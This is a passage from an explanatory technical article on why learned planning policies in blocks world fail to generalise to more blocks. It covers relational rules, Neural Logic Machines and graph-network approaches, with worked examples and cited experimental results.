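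A later layer could correct for this in principle, but it would have to handle totals that never appeared in training. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU MLP becomes a linear function as its input moves away from the origin in any direction. The proof assumes squared loss and idealised training with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. A network may therefore fit a curved function well inside that range but poorly just outside it.

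It follows, under the same assumptions, that a graph neural network (GNN) that combines nodes by adding cannot extrapolate well at finding the largest number of links any node has. A one-layer GNN that takes a maximum at the end can learn this task for all sizes, provided that all nodes have the same features and the training graphs are varied enough. They are not varied enough if they all have the same largest or the same smallest number of links per node, as chains do. A tower of blocks is a chain if each `on` atom is a link, so taking the maximum is not sufficient if training uses only single towers.

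**Attention spreads out.** An attention layer gives each object a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of object k is

exp(eₖ/θ) / Σ exp(eᵢ/θ)

where eₖ is its score and θ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Every object gets some weight, however irrelevant it is, so adding objects takes weight away from the one that matters.

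In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if the attention scores of n objects differ by at most D, softmax can't give any object a weight above exp(D/θ)/n, where θ is the temperature. If D stays fixed as n grows, every weight falls towards zero. They also showed that D has a fixed upper limit, however many items there are, in any network built only from continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention over all items, if the inputs come from a finite set of possible values and the temperature is above zero. A policy that reads blocks through a few predicates can easily meet these conditions.

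To see how fast this happens, take D = 5.69, the average gap measured in the small language model Gemma 2B as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. Suppose the relevant block has the highest score, all the others share the lowest, and θ = 1.

| Blocks | Weight on the relevant block |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 91.1% |
| 300 | 49.7% |
| 488 | 37.8% |

A fifth block makes almost no difference. At 488 blocks, the size of the largest test in the 2023 planning competition, irrelevant blocks get most of the weight. But this depends heavily on the gap, which ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B. At 14.78, irrelevant blocks would get only about 0.02% of the weight, even with 488 blocks.

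Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention layer to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384. Dilution caused only part of the drop, since the wrong item sometimes had the highest score. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

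**Neighbourhoods change.** Each layer of a GNN passes information along one link, so with d layers the result for each node depends only on its surroundings up to d links away. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) calls the information a GNN can get from these surroundings a d-pattern. It proves that if every large graph contains a d-pattern missing from the small ones, some GNN solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on the large ones. The theorem covers whole-graph prediction tasks that a d-layer GNN can solve, and the failing network needs up to three extra layers. The theorem does not show that training will find this network.

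Yehudai and colleagues tested what training finds by creating tasks with a known solution for every graph size. One GNN with random weights provided the correct answers, and a second GNN learned from them. The second network trained on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and was tested on graphs with up to 150. Its errors grew with size when larger graphs also had more links per node. When the average number of links per node stayed the same, it did far better on graphs of the same sizes. The number of nodes mattered less than whether each node's surroundings resembled those in the training graphs.

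This favours blocks world, because each block has at most one block directly above it and one directly below, however many blocks there are. A three-layer GNN that follows only these links uses information from at most three blocks up and three down, so towers of more than about nine blocks contain no new local patterns. The number of neighbours can still grow if the table has its own node, since any number of blocks can stand on it, or if the network links every block to every other, since each of the N blocks then has N − 1 neighbours.

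A GNN can still give a wrong answer when the patterns are familiar. *Tackling Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (2023) shows that rings of different lengths have identical d-patterns if their nodes have no distinguishing features, so a GNN of this kind cannot tell their nodes apart. The deadlocks in Gupta and Nau's proof are rings of blocks in each other's way, so this limitation could matter for finding the shortest plan, but much less for finding a valid one.

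These effects would normally cause a gradual decline, like the one Gros and colleagues measured, so they don't explain why a policy's success rate drops to zero when just one block is added. That sudden failure suggests a problem with the input format or a memorised route.

### Longer plans

A policy can be equally reliable on each move and still fail more often on larger instances, because they need more moves. If each move is right with probability 0.98, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success over n moves is 0.98ⁿ. That is 90% for 5 moves, 55% for 30 and about one in 24,000 for 500. To succeed 90% of the time over 30 moves, the policy would need to get 99.65% of its moves right.

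This calculation exaggerates the problem in ordinary blocks world, where a policy can undo a bad move. If 98% of moves bring the goal one step closer and 2% take it one step further away, a goal 30 steps away takes about 31 moves to reach on average. The calculation is accurate when mistakes are permanent, as when a language model writes out a whole plan in one answer and a single invalid move makes the plan fail.

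Mistakes are also not always independent. A policy that always takes its top-ranked move will fail every time if that move is invalid in even one state on its route.

A tester can measure the share of good moves at each object count to tell whether a policy fails because plans are longer or because it extrapolates poorly to more objects. If the share stays at 98% while success falls, longer plans are enough to explain the decline. If the share also falls, there is another cause. On a robot, the moves themselves can become harder. In Mattes and colleagues' simulations, each attempt to place a cube displaced more of the cubes already in position as the number of cubes grew.

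Distance from the goal causes a further problem for policies that choose moves by predicting the value of each resulting state, which is the total reward still to come. Many algorithms discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to reach. With a discount of 0.9 per move and a reward of 1 at the goal, a state d moves away has a value of 0.9ᵈ. From three moves away, a good move leads to a value of 0.81, and one in the wrong direction leads to 0.66. From thirty moves away, the two values are 0.047 and 0.038, close enough that a prediction error of 0.01, which is harmless at three moves, can reverse the choice.

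A discount closer to 1 slows this decline. With no discount and a fixed penalty of 0.02 per move, the two values differ by 0.04 at every distance, but the network must still predict totals lower than any in training. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that this case is easier, because the value falls linearly with distance, while the discounted value follows a curve. But the network must still infer the distance from the arrangement of the blocks, and that relationship is not linear.

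### Why not train on thirty blocks?

Training on more blocks to fix this is difficult because reinforcement learning starts from nearly random moves and can only learn from differences in reward. In Jiang and Luo's results for random play, those differences quickly disappear as blocks are added. The average and spread of returns imply that random play completed STACK in a little under half of its episodes with four blocks, but in only two or three out of 500 with seven. With seven blocks, it never completed UNSTACK or ON.

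When every episode runs out of time, every episode has the same return of −0.98, so the algorithm has no evidence that one move is better than another. More episodes would eventually help, but the number of arrangements grows so fast with the number of blocks that waiting for a chance success soon becomes impractical. Researchers therefore train on small instances and have to rely on generalisation to larger ones. This difficulty with exploration doesn't explain why a policy already trained on four blocks fails on five.

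The robot experiments by Mattes and colleagues show that a network can accept many objects without being able to learn from them. They trained an attention network on a simulated cube-stacking task with one to seven cubes. It completed 53% of episodes with one cube and none with two or more, even though its training included those numbers. Exploration is a plausible cause, but they did not isolate it. Learning to move one cube was only part of the difficulty. When the network first imitated a policy that could already place a single cube, its success rate rose to 94% with one cube and 20% with two, but it still never succeeded with three.

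### What a relational representation removes

A relational representation removes the first two causes if the network or rule system using it applies the same weights to every object. The atom on(e,d) then passes through the same weights that training has already adjusted for on(b,a), and renaming the blocks changes only the names in the chosen move. The weights must be shared because an MLP with a separate input for each possible atom would still have untrained inputs for e.

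Narrow training still does some harm, but less, because what the policy learns from one state now also applies to every version of that state with the objects renamed. Jiang and Luo's logic agent learned a cliff-walking rule that moves right even when the agent is already against the right-hand wall. This hurt performance only a little from the training start, and noticeably more when they moved the start to the top of the grid.

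The other three causes remain. Sums and attention weights still change with the number of objects, though carefully chosen operations can limit the effect. Thirty blocks still take more moves than four, and representing the input as a set of atoms does not make a learner that begins with random moves any more likely to reach a thirty-block goal.

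## Can policies written as logical rules handle more blocks?

The rule "move any block that sits on another block to the floor" doesn't refer to particular blocks, so it can unstack any number of them. Once a program has learned rules like this, they often carry over to more blocks. Learning them is harder than training a plain neural network and usually takes more help from people.

### Q-values in a tree with variables

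Džeroski and colleagues, who proposed relational reinforcement learning in 2001, built on a standard method called Q-learning. It estimates Q(s,a), the discounted reward a policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. When a move from s to s′ earns a reward r, the new estimate is

Q(s,a) = r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

where γ is the discount and the maximum is over the actions available in s′.

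In its simplest form, Q-learning stores one number, the Q-value, for each state and action, so a table learned with four blocks has no entries for states with five. Džeroski and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a first-order decision tree, which predicts the Q-value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. "First-order" means that the questions contain variables, such as X for whichever block the action moves. After each episode, their program calculates a Q-value for every move, working back from the last, and fits a tree to the results.

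Here is a small invented tree for UNSTACK, with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the move that completes the task. It predicts the Q-value of move(X,Y):

1. Does X sit on a block, and is Y the floor? If not, predict 0.8115.
2. If so, does another block Z also sit on a block? If not, predict 1.
3. If so, does a third block W sit on a block too? If not, predict 0.9. If so, predict 0.81.

The last useful move has a Q-value of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. All other moves are wasted, and their average Q-value across the 73 arrangements of four blocks is 0.8115.

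With four blocks, this tree always picks a useful move. Three blocks are off the floor only when all four form a single column, and the only legal move then is the right one. In all other states, a useful move scores at least 0.9.

With a column of five, the first move is again forced, and it leaves a column of four beside a single block. Three blocks are still off the floor, so the tree predicts 0.81 for the useful move and 0.8115 for the wasted ones. It therefore picks wasted moves until time runs out. The margin is tiny, and a slightly different tree could avoid the error, but the four-block examples give no reason to prefer that tree.

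### Learning which moves are good

Džeroski and colleagues also trained a second kind of tree, which predicts only whether a move is optimal. Their program uses the Q-values to label each move as optimal or not, then fits the new tree to the labels. For UNSTACK, this tree needs only the first question above. The answer does not depend on how many moves remain, so the tree works for any number of blocks.

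In *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, Fern, Yoon and Givan conclude from the published results that trees for Q-values tend to be much larger than trees for policies and to generalise poorly. Later work tried other ways to represent the values, including comparison with stored examples, but Fern and colleagues report that none generalised well to different numbers of objects. Ståhlberg and colleagues also note that a given set of features can often express a policy more easily than a value function.

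The policy tree's labels still come from the Q-values, so errors in the Q-values can carry over to the policy. The tree also learned only three simple tasks: stacking, unstacking and putting one given block on another.

### Pointers instead of names

A rule with variables is one way to avoid naming blocks. Another is to describe blocks from the agent's point of view, as in "the block I am looking at". Linguists call such expressions deictic. A deictic description can stay the same size however many blocks there are, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it.

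Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, found that a deictic representation made learning worse, although it had looked promising. Their simulated agents had to remove anything on top of a green block and then pick it up, in versions of the task with two or three movable blocks. Two deictic agents each had a focus, which they could move from block to block, and a marker that they could leave on a block to find it again. One received details only of the block in focus, and the other also received details of the marked block. A third agent received the colour and position of every block, each under an arbitrary name.

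Judged by the number of possible inputs, the deictic agents had a far easier problem. One had 512 possible inputs and the other 4,096, whether there were two blocks or three. The agent with named blocks had about 10 billion with two blocks and about 3 trillion with three. Yet when all three used the same kind of neural network, the deictic agents learned less well than the agent with named blocks when there were two blocks, and did worse still with three. With a method that grows decision trees, the deictic agents learned faster at first but never mastered the task.

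Finney and colleagues traced the problem to two causes, the first of which is exploration. The effect of picking up a block depends on where the focus is, so a random action that moves the focus can ruin the next several steps. They tested this by making the pick-up action always take the top block of the stack in focus and removing the actions that moved the focus to the marker or the marker to the focus. The deictic agents then learned as fast as the other agent with two blocks and slightly faster with three.

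The second cause is missing information. Suppose the agent is looking at a red block. If its gaze has just moved up from the green block, it knows that the red block is in the way. If its gaze jumped straight from the table to the red block, it can't tell whether the red block is in the way, however far back its memory goes. A good policy would look in a useful order, but the agent doesn't have one while it is still learning.

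These results are evidence against replacing the full state with a few pointers, but not against rules with variables, which apply to every block in a complete description. Finney and colleagues suggest relational representations as one way forward.

### Searching a language of policies

Fern and colleagues searched directly for a policy, written as an ordered list of rules, without learning a value function. Two rules are enough to clear all red blocks: put down any block in the gripper, and otherwise pick up a clear block that is somewhere above a red one. The rule language can also express "blocks in correctly built towers" and "blocks that belong on top of such a tower", the concepts needed for Gupta and Nau's rule.

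To improve a policy, the program samples states and uses a simulator to try every legal action in each. After each action, it follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the total reward. It then builds a new list of rules, adding one rule at a time, to favour the actions with the highest totals. The program repeats these steps with the new policy.

The method fails if the first policy never reaches a goal, which is almost certain when it moves 20 blocks at random. Fern and colleagues kept all 20 blocks but began with easier goals. Their program took a random 20-block state, made a few random moves and used the resulting arrangement as the goal. As the policy improved, these random walks grew from 4 moves to 14, 54 and finally 334. After eight rounds of about five hours each, the policy solved all 100 test problems made from walks of 10,000 moves.

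They then tested the policies on standard problems against FF, a leading planner of the time that searches for a new plan for each problem. They allowed 100 seconds per problem.

| Domain | Size | Learned policy | FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20 blocks | 100% | 81% |
| | 50 blocks | 100% | 28% |
| Logistics | 6 packages | 87% | 100% |
| | 30 packages | 0% | 100% |
| Freecell (a card game) | 8 cards | 36% | 100% |
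| | 52 cards | 0% | 47% |

The same blocks world policy handled both 20 and 50 blocks. With 50 blocks, its plans averaged 151 steps, or about 75 moves. This is strong evidence that learned rules can extrapolate to more blocks.

The learned policies failed in Logistics because a good policy needs the concept of a package on a truck that is already in the package's destination city, and the rule language can't express that concept. The program instead learned long lists of narrow rules, which did not generalise. In one round, the simulated actions that served as training examples solved 97% of problems, but the rules learned from them solved only 70%. Freecell was also difficult because random walks often end in positions with no legal moves, so many of the training goals were dead ends.

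### Rules with adjustable weights

Jiang and Luo learned their rules with the same kind of training used for neural networks. Their method, neural logic reinforcement learning, gives every atom a truth value between 0 and 1. At the start of each decision, atoms that describe the state, such as on(b,a), are 1 if true and 0 if false. The rules determine the values of the other atoms, including those for possible moves.

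The program first generates candidate rules from templates. A template fixes how many arguments the conclusion has, how many extra variables the conditions may contain, and whether the conditions may use invented predicates, which get their meaning only through training. Each candidate has a weight, and the weights of the candidates for the same place add up to 1.

In each round of deduction, the program applies all the candidates at once. For each candidate, it multiplies the truth values of the conditions by the candidate's weight to get the truth value of the conclusion. If two rules support the same atom with values p and q, the combined value is p + q − pq, which never exceeds 1. Each later round uses the values from the previous one, so one rule can build on the conclusions of another.

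The program then turns the truth values of the moves into probabilities of choosing them. If the values add up to more than 1, it scales them down, and if they add up to less, it spreads the missing probability evenly over all actions. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect these probabilities. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can therefore increase the weights of rules that led to high rewards.

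Jiang and Luo found that plain scaling produced convoluted policies, because a good move needs only a higher value than the others, even if all the values are low. Their scheme instead spreads the missing probability evenly. This penalises low values with random moves, which pushes the weights of useful rules towards 1.

### The learned STACK rule and its gap

For STACK, training produced five rules with weights between 0.90 and 0.97. Four define invented predicates, and the fifth uses two of those predicates to choose a move. Under these rules, the agent moves a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high.

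Suppose b sits on a, while c and d stand on the floor. The rules support move(c,b) and move(d,b). Multiplying the weights along the chain of rules gives each move a value of about 0.72. The two values add up to more than 1, so the policy almost always chooses one of these moves. Once c is on b, the rules support only move(d,c), again with a value of 0.72, and the remaining 28% of the probability goes to random actions.

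When all the blocks lie on the floor, there is no column to build on and the rules support no move, so the policy acts at random. Jiang and Luo point out this flaw, which is surprising because every STACK training episode began in that state. But 12 of the 25 possible actions put one block on another, so a random policy starts a column after about two attempts. The wasted attempt lowers the reward by only 0.02, so adding another rule would improve the reward very little during training.

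These figures also explain the policy's score in training. The random start wastes 1.08 moves on average, and uncertainty over the last block wastes another 0.37, so the return should be about 0.911. The measured return was 0.910.

The rules also support no move when every block on the floor has something on top of it. Starting from two columns of two blocks, the policy took about five moves on average, although two are enough. With seven blocks in two columns, only 4 of the 64 actions change anything, so the policy takes 16 steps on average to pick one of them. If it then puts a block on the floor, the rules may move that block straight back to the column it came from. This probably explains why seven-block episodes occasionally ran out of time.

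People can find these gaps by reading the rules, without running a test, but they can't do this with an MLP that has the same training score.

### Neural Logic Machines

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, gave up readable rules in order to learn more complicated ones. Their network stores each property as a list of numbers, one per object, and each relation as a grid of numbers, one per pair of objects. Each layer derives new properties and relations from the old ones in three ways:

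- It copies a property of x to every pair that contains x, so that the network can combine it with relations.
- It turns a relation into a property by taking the maximum over all y, which corresponds to "for some y", or the minimum, which corresponds to "for every y".
- It applies a small neural network, with the same weights for every object or pair, to the results.

For example, Jiang and Luo had to supply by hand which blocks are clear, but the network can work out that x is clear by calculating how false on(y,x) is for each y and taking the minimum. Small errors do not add up in a maximum or minimum as they do in a sum.

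Dong and colleagues trained the network on random starts and goals, beginning with two blocks and adding one whenever it passed an exam, up to twelve. The pass mark rose from 95% in the first lesson to 100% in the last. They then tested it on 1,000 random instances with 10 blocks and 1,000 with 50. It solved all of them, averaging 12 moves for 10 blocks and 84 for 50. One trained network also had no failures on a further 100,000 test instances. A memory network, which reads a list of facts about the blocks, solved none at either size.

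The 50-block instances differ less from the 12-block ones than one might expect from the block counts, though the jump is still impressive. The generator places each new block on the table or on an existing tower, with the table and each tower equally likely. Fifty blocks therefore form about nine towers of five or six blocks, so the tests provide little evidence about very tall towers.

Training was also unreliable, since only four of ten runs passed the final exam. The exam at least identifies the failed runs before anyone tries them on 50 blocks.

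In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to make the results readable again. They kept the layers but replaced each small network with a soft version of "and" or "or" that learns which predicates to combine. During training, a gradually falling temperature pushes each choice towards a single predicate. At the end, the program keeps only the strongest choices, leaving an ordinary set of logical rules that runs faster and uses less memory. Training was also more reliable on at least one hard task, identifying maternal great-uncles in family trees. Seven of ten runs mastered the training examples, compared with two of ten for Neural Logic Machines.

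### Agents of 2025 and 2026

More recent agents often use rules for only part of the task. In *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), the agent uses rules to make high-level decisions. Two learned rules can move any number of blocks to their target locations. If the gripper holds a block whose target is clear, the agent places it there. If the gripper is free, the agent picks up a clear block that still has to reach its target. The rules also work when new blocks appear partway through the task. On their own, they can't swap two blocks, because when the agent picks up the first, the second is occupying its target, and neither rule lets the agent put the first block somewhere else.

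*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a program that learns building rules from 209 demonstrations per task. One such rule puts stone at the bottom of a tower, then brick, glass and wood. The tests include towers taller than those in the training examples, but none has more than four blocks. People also have to write the high-level objective by hand.

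Other systems use rules to speed up a neural network's training. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses if-then rules to steer the network's choice of actions. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its rules from earlier work on small problems. Under one of these rules, an office robot goes to the coffee if it has none and no decoration is in its way. The paper treats the rules as partial policies because they may fail with more items, more sub-goals and longer plans. Variables allow a rule to apply to more objects, but the rule still lacks any step that the small problems never required.

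### What the rules cost

The main drawback is usually the need to choose suitable predicates. Dong and colleagues gave their network the relative height and horizontal position of every pair of blocks, so it can check everything beneath a block in one step. With only on(x,y), it would have to work down the tower block by block. Fern and colleagues built the idea of a chain of blocks into their language, along with predicates that compare the current state with the goal. Their results in Logistics show what can happen when a necessary concept is missing.

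*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) reduces this effort by learning the predicates from demonstrations. With 300 demonstrations, the method had a high success rate in tests that included new positions and new goals. A competing method learned more complex symbols and generalised less well, so the choice of predicates matters even when a program makes it.

Another drawback is that Jiang and Luo had to supply rule templates, though these keep the number of candidate rules manageable. For STACK, a rule for moves has three variables, which allow 39 conditions. There are 741 possible combinations of two conditions and 9,139 of three, and each combination has its own weight. Zimmer and colleagues avoid most of this growth by choosing each condition separately, which would take 78 weights for two conditions and 117 for three.

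More blocks also mean more computation, even if the rules stay the same. With four blocks and the floor, a rule with three variables has 5³ = 125 possible combinations of objects. With 488 blocks, the most in the 2023 planning competition, it has about 117 million. Neural Logic Machines needed only relations between pairs of objects for blocks world, but they represent every block twice, once in the current state and once in the goal. With 488 blocks, they would therefore have 978 objects, including the two floors, and nearly a million pairs in every relation. Dong and colleagues put the practical limit for their method at about 1,000 objects.

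## How can one neural network act on any number of objects?

Adding a block gives a policy another object to process and more moves to choose from. A graph neural network (GNN) can process any number of objects because it applies the same small functions to every object and every relation. To choose a move, it can score the objects instead of a fixed list of moves. Most of the experiments that established this approach in deep reinforcement learning date from 2018 to 2020, and newer systems still use its main parts.

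### One round of message passing, by hand

A GNN stores a list of numbers for each object and links the objects that are related. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the calculation in three steps, which the network repeats several times:

1. For each object i and each neighbour j, compute a message mᵢⱼ = ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ), where hᵢ is the list of numbers for i.
2. Combine the messages to i into one, mᵢ, by taking their sum, mean or maximum.
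3. Update the numbers for i: hᵢ′ = φ(hᵢ, mᵢ).

The functions ψ and φ are small MLPs with learned weights. A sum, mean or maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so renaming the blocks doesn't change the result for each block.

Sussman's anomaly starts with block c on block a, and block b alone on the table. In this example, each block has a single number h, which begins at 1, and a link runs from each block to the one directly beneath it. Each link carries the upper block's number as a message to the lower block. The network takes the largest message m that each block receives, or 0 if it receives none, and updates the block's number to max(0, h − m).

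| Block | Number at the start | Largest message | Number after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1, from c | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The number now shows which blocks are clear, a fact that Jiang and Luo had to supply as a separate predicate.

A second round can bring in the goal, which is to have a on b and b on c. Each block now receives a message m from the block it belongs on, and its value h becomes max(0, h + m − 1). The result is 1 only for a block that is clear and has a clear destination. This gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for a, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for b, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for c, which gets no message because it belongs on the table.

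A policy that relied on this number would put b on c, which is a mistake because c is still on top of a. To avoid this mistake, the network also has to work out whether c is already in place, which in general depends on every block underneath. Information moves only one link per round, so it takes nine rounds to get from the bottom of a ten-block tower to the top. Real networks store many numbers for each object, often 64, so they can work out several facts at once.

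With thirty blocks in one column, the first round has 29 messages instead of one. After that round, the top block has a value of 1 and each of the others has a 0. The network does more computation, but it uses the same functions ψ and φ, with all their weights already trained.

### Messages between every pair

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are built around self-attention, which is message passing with a link between every pair of objects. The network computes three lists from each object's numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how relevant object j is to object i, and the softmax function described earlier, with a temperature of 1, turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ. The combined message to object i is the sum of wᵢⱼvⱼ over all j.

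Suppose the scores for messages to a are 0 from a itself, 0 from b and 3 from c. The weights are then 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91, so the message is mostly c's value, much as if there were a link from c to a. If 27 more blocks are added, each with a score of 0, the weight on c falls to 0.41. This is the dilution described earlier.

Attention doesn't require specified links between objects, but the network still needs the information those links would provide. For example, if the input doesn't include which block is on which, the network has to infer this from the blocks' positions.

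The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of objects. In *Scaling Up without Fading Out*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025) found this a serious obstacle when planning drone missions on a grid, where every square is an object. A 15 × 15 grid has 225 squares, so linking every square to every other in each direction takes 50,400 links. Linking each square only to its immediate neighbours takes at most 900. The team could train on larger grids than before by using these sparse links and adding each square's distance and direction from the goal as inputs.

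In practice, efficiency also depends on the hardware. Joshi points out that graphics processors are very efficient at the large matrix multiplications that attention uses, and much less efficient at passing messages along irregular links. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) nevertheless found that graph attention required significantly more computation than ordinary message passing and performed no better on their decision problems.

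### Choosing a move in two steps

When thirty blocks are all on the table, there are 870 ways to put one on another. With a hundred blocks there are 9,900.

One solution is to score every legal move separately. Ståhlberg and colleagues do this by evaluating the state each move leads to. Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020), in *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe each move by its effects, the atoms it makes true or false. A small MLP then scores the move from these effects and the network's numbers for the objects and links involved. Both methods work for any number of moves, but the computation grows with that number.

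Janisch and colleagues instead choose the two blocks one after the other:

π(move(x,y) | s) = π(x | s) × π(y | x, s)

The network first scores every object as a candidate for x, turns the scores into probabilities and samples an object from them. It then marks the chosen object with an extra input and runs more rounds of message passing, so that the mark affects the other objects' numbers. Finally, it scores every object as a candidate for y. If c has probability 0.9 in the first step, and the table has probability 0.8 once c is chosen, the probability of move(c,table) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

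The choice of y has to depend on x. Suppose moving b onto c and moving d onto e are equally good. A policy that drew x and y independently would choose b onto e or d onto c half the time.

For thirty blocks and the table, choosing a move in two steps takes 31 + 31 = 62 scores, whereas scoring every pair takes 31² = 961. For 488 blocks, the two methods take 978 and 239,121 scores. If an action has p arguments and there are n objects, the number of combinations grows as nᵖ, while the computation needed to choose one argument at a time grows linearly with n, as long as the number of links does too. Policy-gradient training works as usual, because it needs only the probability of the move the policy made.

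Choosing the most probable x first can miss the policy's most probable move, a small drawback when a tester wants that move. Suppose the policy picks c as x with probability 0.6, split evenly between two destinations, and b with probability 0.4, with only one destination. Starting with c leads to a move with probability 0.3, although moving b has probability 0.4.

### From five blocks to thirty

After training on five blocks, the policy of Janisch and colleagues solved 98% of instances with 10 blocks, 78% with 20 and 54% with 30. When they trained on 10 blocks from the start, the policy failed to learn, so this method could solve the larger instances only by training on smaller ones first. The results come from the best of eight trained policies, so a typical run may do worse.

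To estimate how much of the decline is due to the limit of 100 steps, we can roughly compare that limit with the number of moves it takes to put every block on the table and then build the goal. If all arrangements are equally likely, ten blocks form three towers on average, so about seven blocks have to come down and about seven have to go up again. The table lists the same calculation for the other sizes.

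| Blocks | Solved | Moves to dismantle and rebuild | Limit divided by moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | about 14 | 7 |
| 20 | 78% | about 31 | 3 |
| 30 | 54% | about 49 | 2 |

A policy that took twice as many moves as this simple method would finish well within the limit with ten blocks but run out of time on about half the instances with thirty. The 54% figure is therefore a minimum that a longer limit could raise.

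Longer plans alone probably don't explain the decline. If 2% of 14-move plans fail because of a single fatal mistake, and mistakes are equally likely on every move, the policy should solve 96% of instances with 20 blocks and 93% with 30. The actual decline is much steeper. The policy either makes worse choices when there are more blocks or wastes so many moves that it reaches the move limit.

Janisch and colleagues also used a modified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The policy trained only on 10 × 10 levels and solved 89% of 15 × 15 levels with five boxes. This is good evidence that the policy generalizes to larger grids but weaker evidence that it generalizes to more boxes, because the test levels had at most two more boxes than the training levels.

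Their other domain, SysAdmin, is a network of computers that fail at random, and a failure makes neighbouring computers more likely to fail. The policy chooses which ones to restart. Janisch and colleagues used it to show that a policy can act on several objects at once. Ten computers give 1,024 possible sets to restart, but a neural network that decides separately whether to restart each one needs only ten probabilities. The policy also transferred to computer networks of different sizes. SysAdmin should be easier to scale than blocks world, since whether a computer needs restarting depends mainly on that computer and its neighbours, whereas the right place for a block can depend on a whole tower.

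The blocks world experiment shows that the complete system can extrapolate, but it had no MLP for comparison. The system combined a list of objects, the relations among them and shared weights, so the experiment can't show which of these were needed for extrapolation.

### From four blocks to a hundred, with help from search

Rivlin and colleagues went to larger problems, training on four blocks and testing on 5 to 100. Their graph links every pair of blocks and records any relation between them on the link. In blocks world, each node combined its messages by taking the maximum, so small errors did not add up. The policy earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in time and nothing otherwise. They also gave the network the previous state, because the policy tended to move back and forth between the same states, especially on large instances.

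In the tests, the policy ran inside a search program. The program picked a promising action, then followed the policy from there to check whether it reached the goal. If it didn't, the program tried another action, for up to ten minutes per instance. This let the policy recover from mistakes that would have made a single attempt fail.

Rivlin and colleagues compared the combination of learned policy and search with Fast Downward, a leading planning program, on 50 instances from each of five domains. The combination solved more instances in the same time in blocks world. It roughly matched Fast Downward in three other domains, even though its software generated states much more slowly. They also report that it expanded fewer states in those four domains, but that comparison is less informative because their program follows the policy through many further states each time it expands one.

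In the same four domains, following the policy alone solved all but the hardest instances. The clearest case was Gripper, where a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. After training with three balls, the policy was usually still optimal with hundreds of balls, since the best strategy is to carry two on each trip however many there are.

The exception was Logistics, where the policy did well with one or two packages in training but failed to generalise to instances with 8 to 40. Rivlin and colleagues suggest this is because packages share trucks and aeroplanes, so sending a truck for one package can interfere with collecting another. They didn't test this explanation, and limits on what a GNN can express may also have contributed.

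Their success rates appear only as curves over test sets that mix small and large instances, so there is no separate number for 100 blocks. The result also can't be compared directly with the 54% that Janisch and colleagues report for 30 blocks, which came from one attempt of at most 100 steps. The experiment compared the method only with a conventional planner, so it doesn't show how much a graph network improves on other networks.

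### Shared weights and known contacts in a glued tower

An earlier experiment comes closer to isolating these factors. *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (Hamrick, Allen and colleagues, 2018) used simulated towers of 2 to 10 blocks that would partly collapse under gravity. Before gravity acts, the agent can glue pairs of touching blocks. It loses a point for each attempt to use glue and gains a point for each block that stays still. It gains ten more points if it keeps the tower stable with as little glue as possible.

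Three kinds of network learned through Q-learning. Each received the position and orientation of every block, so none had to identify the objects itself.

- The MLP had separate weights for each block, and each tower size had its own MLP.
- The fully connected graph network had the same inputs and outputs as the MLP but applied the same weights to every block and every pair.
- The sparse graph network also received a list of which blocks were touching, and linked only those.

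The fully connected graph network earned 884 more points than the MLPs over the 135 test towers, where the highest possible score was 1,977. Since the inputs and outputs were the same, most of this gain must come from the way the network processes objects and pairs, including its shared weights. The graph network also learned from all the tower sizes together, which could have helped, but when Hamrick and colleagues trained a single MLP on every size, filling the unused inputs with zeros, it scored only 78 points in total.

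The sparse network earned another 183 points. On the same towers, 25 people averaged 900 points, which is between the scores of the MLPs and the fully connected network.

Hamrick and colleagues tested generalisation by training new graph networks without any towers of 7 or 10 blocks, then measuring how much this reduced the reward on those sizes. They scaled reward so that 0 is the reward for doing nothing and 1 is the highest possible.

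| Network | Reward lost on 7 blocks | Reward lost on 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected graph network | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| Sparse graph network | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both networks coped with seven blocks, which is within the training range. With ten blocks, one more than the largest tower in training, the fully connected network lost almost half of the available reward. Shared weights therefore let the network accept a larger tower but didn't make it act well on one.

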